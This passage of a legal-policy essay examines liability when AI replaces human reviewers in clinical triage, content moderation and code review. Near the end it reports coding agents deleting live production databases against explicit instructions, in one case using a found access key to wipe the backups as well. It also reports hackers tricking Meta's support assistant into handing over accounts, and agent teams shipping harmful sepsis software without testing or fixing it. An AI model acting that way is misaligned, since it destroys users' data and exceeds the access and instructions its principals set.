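American law uses the clinician's ability to check software to decide how closely to regulate it. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the makers of that software avoid the FDA's device requirements. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

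1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision, or makes recommendations to the professional, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

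The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The output should also show gaps, such as missing patient data.

Under the FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. In an example close to the clinic's problem, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking. The same software remains a regulated device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

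Under that distinction, chest-pain triage software is a regulated device. Rehiring the nurse would not change this, because the decision would still be urgent. Without her, the product would advise patients directly, which also makes it a device. But the FDA does not enforce its requirements against every kind of device software, so this classification alone does not show that the agency has examined the product.

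Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aviation article from 2004. The Pakistani and German-led experiments now provide much better evidence for that concern. They also suggest that the FDA puts too much weight on time pressure, because doctors who had several minutes and could see the sources still accepted wrong answers. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), also a law firm's commentary, adds that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

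The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so a product can meet it even if nurses at a busy clinic never open the explanation. A maker that has satisfied the FDA on this point has not shown that anybody checks the product's work, and a court deciding on the duty of care should ask for evidence that somebody does.

### Two safety cases in the NHS

The NHS in England asks both the manufacturers of health IT systems and the organisations that use them to assess the risks. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to user organisations. Each party must produce its own clinical safety case, which sets out how the system could harm patients and the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under NHS guidance, a user organisation should make sure that the manufacturer has complied with DCB0129, carry out its own clinical risk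 assessment, and not adopt a product that falls short.

Separate safety cases suit a product whose safety depends partly on where it is used. The developer might claim in its safety case that a nurse's review will catch calls the model has under-rated. The clinic should then show in its own that it has a nurse with enough time and information to do so. If it cannot, the two documents will show, before anyone gets hurt, that both organisations are relying on a safeguard neither has provided.

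However, theversions of the standards in use date from 2018, including DCB0160, which is set out in NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018). NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow new standards to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers directly. NHS England expects revised versions to use these powers.

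NHS England also acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. In 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers told it that the standards needed rules on AI and better monitoring after a product goes live, and that existing enforcement was insufficient. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026. The revised standards could usefully require any safety case that relies on human review to include a measurement of how many errors the reviewers catch.

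### When "the clinician decides" stops being true

No single error rate marks the point at which the clinician stops deciding. At the earlier rate of one mishandled chest-pain call in a thousand, the clinic's nurse would encounter a mistake about once in 20 months. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes how people's attention fades when they monitor a system that is nearly always right. If the product mishandled one call in ten, the nurse would encounter about five mistakes a month and would probably stay alert, but the clinic should not use a product that inaccurate. A more accurate product makes fewer mistakes, but the nurse may be less likely to catch each one.

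Caseload and time are easier to turn into numbers, here for the clinic's 2,500 calls a month.

| Nurse's reviewing time each month | Time per call | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 4 minutes | Read the transcript, form her own view and ring some callers back |
| 42 hours | 1 minute | Read the transcript once |
| 10 hours | 14 seconds | Read the recommendation and approve it |

With 14 seconds per call, the nurse is not meaningfully deciding anything, whatever her role in the contract. With one minute, she can catch a mistake that is obvious from the transcript, but she cannot catch the product's failure to ask a question. The clinic could let her skip the low-risk calls and spend her ten hours on the 50 about chest pain, which would give her 12 minutes for each. The Swedish trial used its radiologists in a similar way. This approach works only if the product recognises the dangerous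 calls.

A nurse needs enough time to review the product's answers, but the experiments show that time does not guarantee a good review. A better measure is how often she overrules the product when it makes a mistake that a competent nurse working alone would have caught. In the earlier example, the product wrongly kept ten callers with classic heart attack symptoms at home. The nurse would catch about nine of those errors if she resisted wrong answers as often as Chanda's physicians did when the sources looked unconvincing, but only three or four if she resisted them as often as the physicians did when a source looked convincing. Those physicians were answering dermatology questions, not handling phone calls, so these figures only illustrate the possible range.

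Half is a reasonable dividing line. If the nurse catches fewer than half of these mistakes, the product's answer usually prevails when the two would have disagreed, and it is false to say that "the clinician decides" the calls most likely to injure someone. No court has adopted such a test, and a safe service should aim to catch far more than half.

A clinic can measure how often the nurse catches the model's errors by adding invented calls with known mistakes to her queue, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A few dozen calls are enough, since a nurse who misses one mistake in ten would have about a 4% chance of catching all of 30. The clinic would have to make sure that the invented calls don't make real callers wait longer. Agreement rates can't replace this test, because the nurse will often agree with the product both when it is good and when she has stopped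 checking. This is a weakness in the Utah pilots, which relax review partly based on agreement rates.

If the nurse has the time, the evidence and a good record of catching planted mistakes, the clinic can remain liable for her carelessness as her employer. If the clinic gives her 14 seconds a call, a claim that she was personally careless should usually fail, because a competent nurse could not have done better in that time. The clinic should be liable instead, since it set the caseload and could have measured the result.

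The application developer should share that responsibility if it sold the product on the basis that one nurse could check 2,500 calls in ten hours, or if it relied on her review without testing whether nurses catch the product's mistakes. In the English taskforce's radiology example, one condition of the duty is that the developer could have known how hard its product's errors are for clinicians to detect. After the experiments of 2025 and 2026, a developer of medical AI will find it difficult to argue that it could not have known this. Htin would go further and presume that a developer was negligent when its AI causes unexplained harm, unless it can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. That would help patients who cannot obtain the evidence, but a developer could follow such a standard and still sell a product whose mistakes nurses do not notice.

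## Content moderation: whether there was a duty to inherit

The triage nurse's employer owed callers a duty of care, so the question there is who holds that duty once an AI product replaces her. In content moderation, the first question is whether the platform owed a duty at all. Suppose a man posts a woman's address and urges people to burn her house down. She reports the post, the platform leaves it up, and somebody sets fire to the house. When a human moderator made that mistake, the woman usually had no claim for damages against the platform. If the platform owed her nothing, there is no duty to inherit when an AI product replaces the moderator. For the same reason, she would get little help from the American rule in section 324A, which makes a company answer for a duty it takes over from its customer.

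On the opposing view, a company can acquire a duty through its own conduct, for example by designing a feature that endangers people or by learning that someone is planning an attack. Large platforms also do more of the work themselves as they automate. Meta (2026) says it will rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules as it deploys more advanced AI. Whereas automation adds companies to the chain at the clinic, at Meta it removes contractors and leaves the platform as both maker and deployer of the AI.

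Long before social media, courts were reluctant to hold one party liable for another's violence. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), Joanna Michael dialled 999 to report that her former partner was coming back to attack her. Two police forces handled the call and gave it too low a priority, and he killed her before officers arrived. The UK Supreme Court held by a majority that the police owed her no duty of care in negligence. The operator had promised only to pass the call on. If the police owe no duty after such a call, a platform that has only received a report is unlikely to owe one.

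### Section 230 and its limits

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, counted as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress thought this punished companies for moderating and passed section 230 the following year. Under section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

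Courts read the first protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing in posts that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran received death threats. A federal appeals court held that section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company about the posts. In the United States, the woman's report would therefore make no difference, whether a moderator or a model rejected it, because the law protects the decision to leave the post up.

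A company that sells moderation software has some protection of its own, because Section 230 also covers those who supply the technical means of restricting access to objectionable material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), an appeals court applied this provision to a security company whose software had blocked another firm's programs.

The main limit is that a claim can proceed if it does not depend on treating the company as a publisher. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a man had posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs, and a Yahoo executive promised her to have the profiles taken down. The appeals court rejected her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a task it had taken on, but allowed a claim based on the promise. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash could sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because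 their claim concerned Snapchat's design.

Judges disagree about whether a platform's recommendations are its own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that they were when TikTok's algorithm showed a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died after copying it. Another appeals court rejected a similar argument against Facebook the next year.

Even where section 230 does not protect a platform, the platform may owe no duty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that platforms had helped the group by failing to remove its accounts. The US Supreme Court ruled against them without relying on section 230, and noted that they had identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers who use its service illegally.

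### The 2026 verdicts on design

In March 2026, two juries found against platforms on claims that were not based on individual posts. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. said that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had made her a compulsive user as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their services and had failed to warn users. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and added $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had told jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other users posted.

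A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. It imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles. The hardest question on appeal in K.G.M.'s case is whether anyone can separate the harm done by endless scrolling from the harm done by the videos, since endless scrolling holds people's attention only if the videos interest them.

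These verdicts don't help the woman whose address is online, because her complaint concerns a single post. They matter much more to a different group of employees, who reviewed new features before launch to check whether they might harm children or expose private data. The platform's duty to design its service carefully covers those risks, and the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had broken that duty. So there is a duty to inherit when Meta automates these reviews, as it is now doing.

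Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, describe internal documents that set out the change. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the steps needed to address them. The team then confirms that it has taken those steps. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants a second opinion. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit the results, but the documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of youth risk and AI safety. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Meta's chief privacy officer told staff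 that automation had made its compliance work more accurate and reliable.

If one of those instant decisions approves a feature that injures a teenager, Meta cannot blame the system, because Meta designed the feature and chose how to check it. A jury might also hold it against Meta that the team in a hurry to launch the feature got to decide whether anyone else should review it.

### Statutory duties in Europe and Britain

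The EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for a user's illegal post until the platform knows about it. A sufficiently precise report can supply that knowledge. If the platform then fails to act promptly, it loses its protection, but the woman still needs a rule of national law that makes the platform liable for the fire. The Act does not require platforms to monitor everything users post. It gives users a right to seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaking the Act's rules.

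The Act allows AI to make every first decision about a post, but the platform must tell the affected user whether it used automation and must publish indicators of its automated systems' accuracy and error rate. If a user complains about a decision, including a decision to leave up a post that the user reported, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

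The protection Article 20 provides depends on how much time those staff have for each complaint. If a platform removes 10 million videos in Europe in three months and users challenge 2% of the removals, it has 200,000 complaints to review. At two minutes each, they would take about 6,700 hours, or the work of 13 full-time employees in that period. At ten seconds each, one employee could review nearly all of them. Ten-second reviews may satisfy the article's wording, but they have the same weakness as a nurse approving a triage recommendation every 14 seconds.

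Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 uses the phrase "duties of care" in a different sense from the one used for the clinic. A platform must assess the risk of illegal content on its service and run proportionate systems to reduce it, and it has further duties to protect children. It owes these duties to the public through a regulator, Ofcom, which can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act does not give injured users a right to claim damages.

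Both laws place their duties on the platform itself, so no duty has to transfer when the platform dismisses its moderators. The dismissals do change the evidence that the platform is meeting those duties. In 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed TikTok on this point. DIGIT reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, questioned how TikTok could protect users as the Act requires while cutting its safety staff. TikTok replied that the changes were meant only to make moderation faster and more effective. The committee was not persuaded, and Onwurah said the company had "come up empty", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

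### The moderators who left

TikTok had put more than 400 London jobs at risk, LBC reports. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the company dismissed 300 moderators there in August 2025, after cutting 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced that it would cut 667 posts in Ireland, 40% of its Irish workforce. Most were in the department that handles safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. The union says they include specialists in child abuse material and violent extremism, as well as people who write the rules. TikTok plans to create 320 new posts in Dublin, so the net loss is about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). In the United States, TikTok is closing its Nashville office and cutting 250 jobs, including those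 of moderators, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.

Relying on the Financial Times, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI handled half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target applies only to certain formats. Meta has said that people will continue to play a key part in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

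There is little evidence of how these changes affected users. Meta reports that in early tests its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. It also says one system reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. These results give some reason to expect better moderation, but Meta chose the categories and did not publish the underlying error rates.

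TikTok's main figure is less informative. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. A system that missed every threat written in Welsh could still score 97%, because the percentage measures how TikTok found the videos it removed, not how many dangerous videos stayed up or how many harmless ones came down.

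Critics often point to X, which cut its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* cites research that found that use of derogatory terms rose 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people. But X also changed its rules and restored banned accounts, so those figures don't isolate the effect of losing staff, and they are even weaker evidence of the effect of replacing staff with AI.

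Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's accounts, and that about 20,000 Instagram accounts were affected. Section 230 would be an awkward defence for Meta, because the assistant handed over an account instead of publishing somebody's post. A platform can lose the protection it had as a host when its AI acts for users.

### Tumbler Ridge

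Companies that run chatbots also moderate their users, but they screen private conversations in which their own model writes the replies. The Garcia and Raine cases concerned what a chatbot told a vulnerable user, while the claims over a school shooting in Canada concern how a company handled something a user told its chatbot.

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police. The company has said that it banned the account and that the conversations did not then meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It later found that she had opened a second account.

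Who decided not to contact the police is in dispute. British Columbia alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting them and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The complaint attributes this allegation, which no court has tested, to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

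Families of victims brought seven lawsuits in California. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school brought 30 more, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September, seeking money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its claim for money may be harder to win than the families' claims, because American courts often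 refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer.

Section 230 may not decide these cases. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a woman sue a modelling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find and rape women but did not warn her. A warning would not have required the site to remove or change any post. OpenAI could reply that it learned of the danger from the user's own messages, while the website learned from an outside source. The families would also have to show that OpenAI owed a duty and that a call to the police would probably have prevented the attack.

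### Whether a duty to warn fits

The best-known duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim or telling the police.

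The duty is an exception to the general rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from somebody else. It depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and the California court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a claimant needs a special relationship of this kind. ChatGPT's users may confide in it as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI can learn of a danger that the victims cannot discover. But OpenAI does not examine or treat its users, and its reviewers do not belong to a profession with settled standards for judging dangerousness.

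The victims also have to be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, and did so within a day of going home. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not named a victim. The Tumbler Ridge claimants would have a stronger case if Van Rootselaar's conversations pointed to the school. They could also argue that a single call to the police is much easier than warning a neighbourhood.

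An AI service may screen millions of users, far more than the few dozen patients a therapist may see. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them will attempt a serious attack this year. Its screening system flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, which produces about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users is dangerous, so a duty to report every flag would send police to the homes of thousands of people who are not planning an attack, such as novelists and angry teenagers. If trained reviewers then clear 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the correct flags, 81 of the remaining 181 users are dangerous, and it is reasonable to call the police about all 181.

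A duty to warn therefore makes much more sense when a human reviewer has concluded that a user is dangerous than when software has only flagged a conversation. If OpenAI's staff concluded that Van Rootselaar was a serious danger and its leaders overruled them, the case is closer to *Tarasoff* than the phrase "automated screening" suggests, because people read the conversations and decided what to do. A court could reasonably recognise a duty on those facts without requiring companies to report everything their software flags.

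But if only a human conclusion creates the duty, a company can avoid it by employing no reviewers. Legislatures can deal with this more directly than courts. American federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. It also permits them to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act goes further and requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue, but the law does not cover threats to others.

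### What automation did to the duty

In the United States and Britain, the woman with her address online had almost no legal protection against the platform, so automation took almost none away. She had depended on a moderator's common sense and on an employer that chose to pay for it and was free to stop. The clearest private duty of care in the old system was owed to the moderators. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had traumatised them. AI that spares people from watching traumatic material reduces that harm, even if it does nothing for the woman.

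Chat services come closest to having a new duty. Schools had already hired companies such as Gaggle to scan pupils' school accounts for threats of violence, but OpenAI built its own system that found the conversations, and it says it applied a threshold for reporting them. If the courts accept the families' claims, the duty will have come from OpenAI's knowledge of the conversations and its decision about reporting them, because there was no employer of human moderators to inherit it from.

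## Code review: losses that negligence and product law often leave out

Customers who suffer from bad code usually have a paid contract with the company responsible, which the woman in the moderation example lacked, but they may have little else to rely on. Suppose a software company charges a furniture wholesaler €2,000 a month for an order system. An AI agent writes a change to the system, nobody reads it before release, and the change scrambles a week of orders. The wholesaler loses €400,000 in sales, but nobody is hurt and nothing physical is damaged.

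The wholesaler mostly can't sue for negligence or under product liability law, though a patient could have if the same mistake had reached the software in her insulin pump and injured her. The European product liability directive does not cover a business's losses, and negligence law usually excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The wholesaler therefore depends on its contract. If the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the wholesaler can recover at most €24,000, or 6% of its loss.

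This result can reasonably be defended because the wholesaler could have paid more for a higher cap or bought insurance, and it knows better than the software company what its orders are worth. The objection is that customers relied on code review without writing it into a contract, so a supplier may be able to stop reviewing code without breaking any express promise.

### The economic-loss rule

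*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) illustrates the English rule. A contractor's workers carelessly dug through the cable that supplied a steelworks, cutting its power for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal compensated the steelworks for the damage to the metal in its furnace and for the lost profit on that metal. It awarded nothing for the lost profit on four more batches that the steelworks could have melted during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

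American law has a similar rule for products. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective ship turbines damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies that had chartered the ships could not recover their losses under product liability, because contract law is the proper protection for what a buyer bargained for.

The rule exists partly because one careless line of code can stop thousands of businesses, whose customers and suppliers lose money too. Without a limit, a small mistake could lead to claims that no company could predict or insure. Courts make exceptions, for example when an adviser takes on responsibility for a client's finances and the client relies on the advice. An engineer who approves a colleague's change has rarely dealt with the customer, so this exception seldom helps the customer recover losses.

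Under English law, a business that supplies a service also promises to use reasonable care and skill, unless the contract validly excludes that promise. The wholesaler could argue that a careful software company would have had a person read the code change. The strength of that argument depends on what careful companies now do.

### What the reviewer did, and how much AI does now

Earlier research cited in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) found that developers review code to spread knowledge, keep the team aware of changes and share ownership of the code, as well as to find faults. Only about 15% of the edits that followed a review fixed functional faults, while most made other improvements, such as to structure and documentation. Approval also identified who had reviewed a change, so if the order system failed, the supplier could ask that engineer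 what she had checked. Review also meant that at least two people had some understanding of the code.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that human developers then review this code.

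AI is also taking over some of the reviewing. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot, the company's AI product, carries out more than one in five code reviews on its site. Over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request, a proposed change that somebody has to accept before it joins the main code. At Anthropic, code output per engineer tripled in a year, and review became a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. The tool does not approve changes, and Anthropic says approval is "still a human call". Both companies sell coding tools and benefit from such figures, but Anthropic's also suggest that human review was often thin before AI took over any of it.

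### What an AI reviewer catches

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people had since confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half later. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments for 79.6% of the pull requests where a human reviewer had caught it and 64.2% of those where it was found only later.

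The study also reports that people and AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The researchers chose half the bugs because a person had caught them, so that figure depends on the sample, and the separate rates are more useful. A company that replaced these human reviewers with AI would catch about 64 of every 100 bugs the reviewers used to miss, but it would miss about 20 of every 100 they used to catch. The triage product posed the same problem, because it did better on average but made some mistakes that a competent person would have prevented. If one of those 20 bugs scrambles the wholesaler's orders, the wholesaler has a fairly good argument that its supplier fell short of reasonable care.

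AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that could only be found by knowing the rest of the project. On 800 pull requests from one company's private code, where such bugs were more common, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. AI was better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

False alarms can lead engineers to ignore the tool, but Yang and colleagues did not measure them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect, but they may not have marked every incorrect one.

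### How closely people still read

In GitHub projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people, the agents' seem to get human review about as often as the people's. Counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those projects and 31% of the people's. The paper's overall figures, the best known on human review of AI-written code, sound worse. It examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest. Somebody may also have read a change without leaving a record.

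The bigger difference is who wrote the change. A colleague whose code goes unreviewed has at least written it and can explain it, while an agent's unreviewed code may never have been read by a person. People were also less involved than the counts suggest. In the same projects, about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people.

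Labelling code as AI-written may not produce a more thorough review. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers falsely labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts, but their eye movements did not show a more detailed inspection. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults.

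Part of the problem is how much code agents produce. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents thought line-by-line review could not keep up.

Security flaws are a good reason to keep reviewing AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and newer models did no better. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites other work showing that newer models produce fewer flaws, though still some. In their own experiments, the researchers gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was insecure.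 In a separate set of web-application tasks, insecure neighbouring code reduced secure solutions by only 3.4% compared with no neighbouring code.

When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. A supplier could therefore find many of these flaws just by asking the agent to review its code, so a supplier that never does this is harder to defend.

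### When agents review each other

A company short of human reviewers might have its agents check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* on several tasks, including building software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

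With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own parts of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

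Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked with three models but inconsistently with the other two. The most reliable fix was a safety lead and a written safety specification. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the three behaviours explained them less well. The study used only Claude models, and a Claude model also classified the agents' behaviour.

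These results support the old practice of recording who approved something, because somebody has to be responsible for the whole system and able to change it. But an AI acting as safety lead cannot owe anyone a duty of care. The company that sets up the team decides whether to have a safety lead, so the company should be responsible for the harm if it leaves out that role.

### Agents that delete databases

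Reviewing the finished code would not prevent some of the worst losses, which come from what agents do while they work. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The researchers relied on developers' own accounts and did not seek a representative sample.

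- **Replit, July 2025.** Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Lemkin later managed to restore the data.
- **PocketOS, April 2026.** An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, wiped this start-up's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a blog post, adds that it found an access key in the code and deleted the backups too. The apology came from the agent, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.
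- **An unnamed developer, July 2026.** Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The model accepted the blame, but backups restored only part of the data, so the developer bore the rest of the loss.

An agent can apologize to a customer but can't compensate them, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. Replit could offer a refund because it was an identifiable company that sold the tool, but the refunded fees may be far less than the value of a lost database. Even news reports can confuse the roles of the companies involved. Mallett describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, although a separate company makes Cursor and Anthropic supplied only the model.

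PocketOS would probably have to claim under its contracts, because it is unsettled whether deleting data counts as property damage. A supplier would also reply that somebody had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. That is a fair point against the deployer, but a tool maker can foresee that this will happen and could require a person to confirm any command that deletes a live database.

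In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon had apologised to shoppers for one of the outages. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. An approval rule gives the company someone to question after a failure, but it helps customers only if the senior engineers have time to read the changes.

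### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A lawsuit over ordinary software may show when a supplier's liability cap can fail. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. According to the Australian radio station 2LT, Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, for a net loss of $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer argued that the company owed less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press article *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

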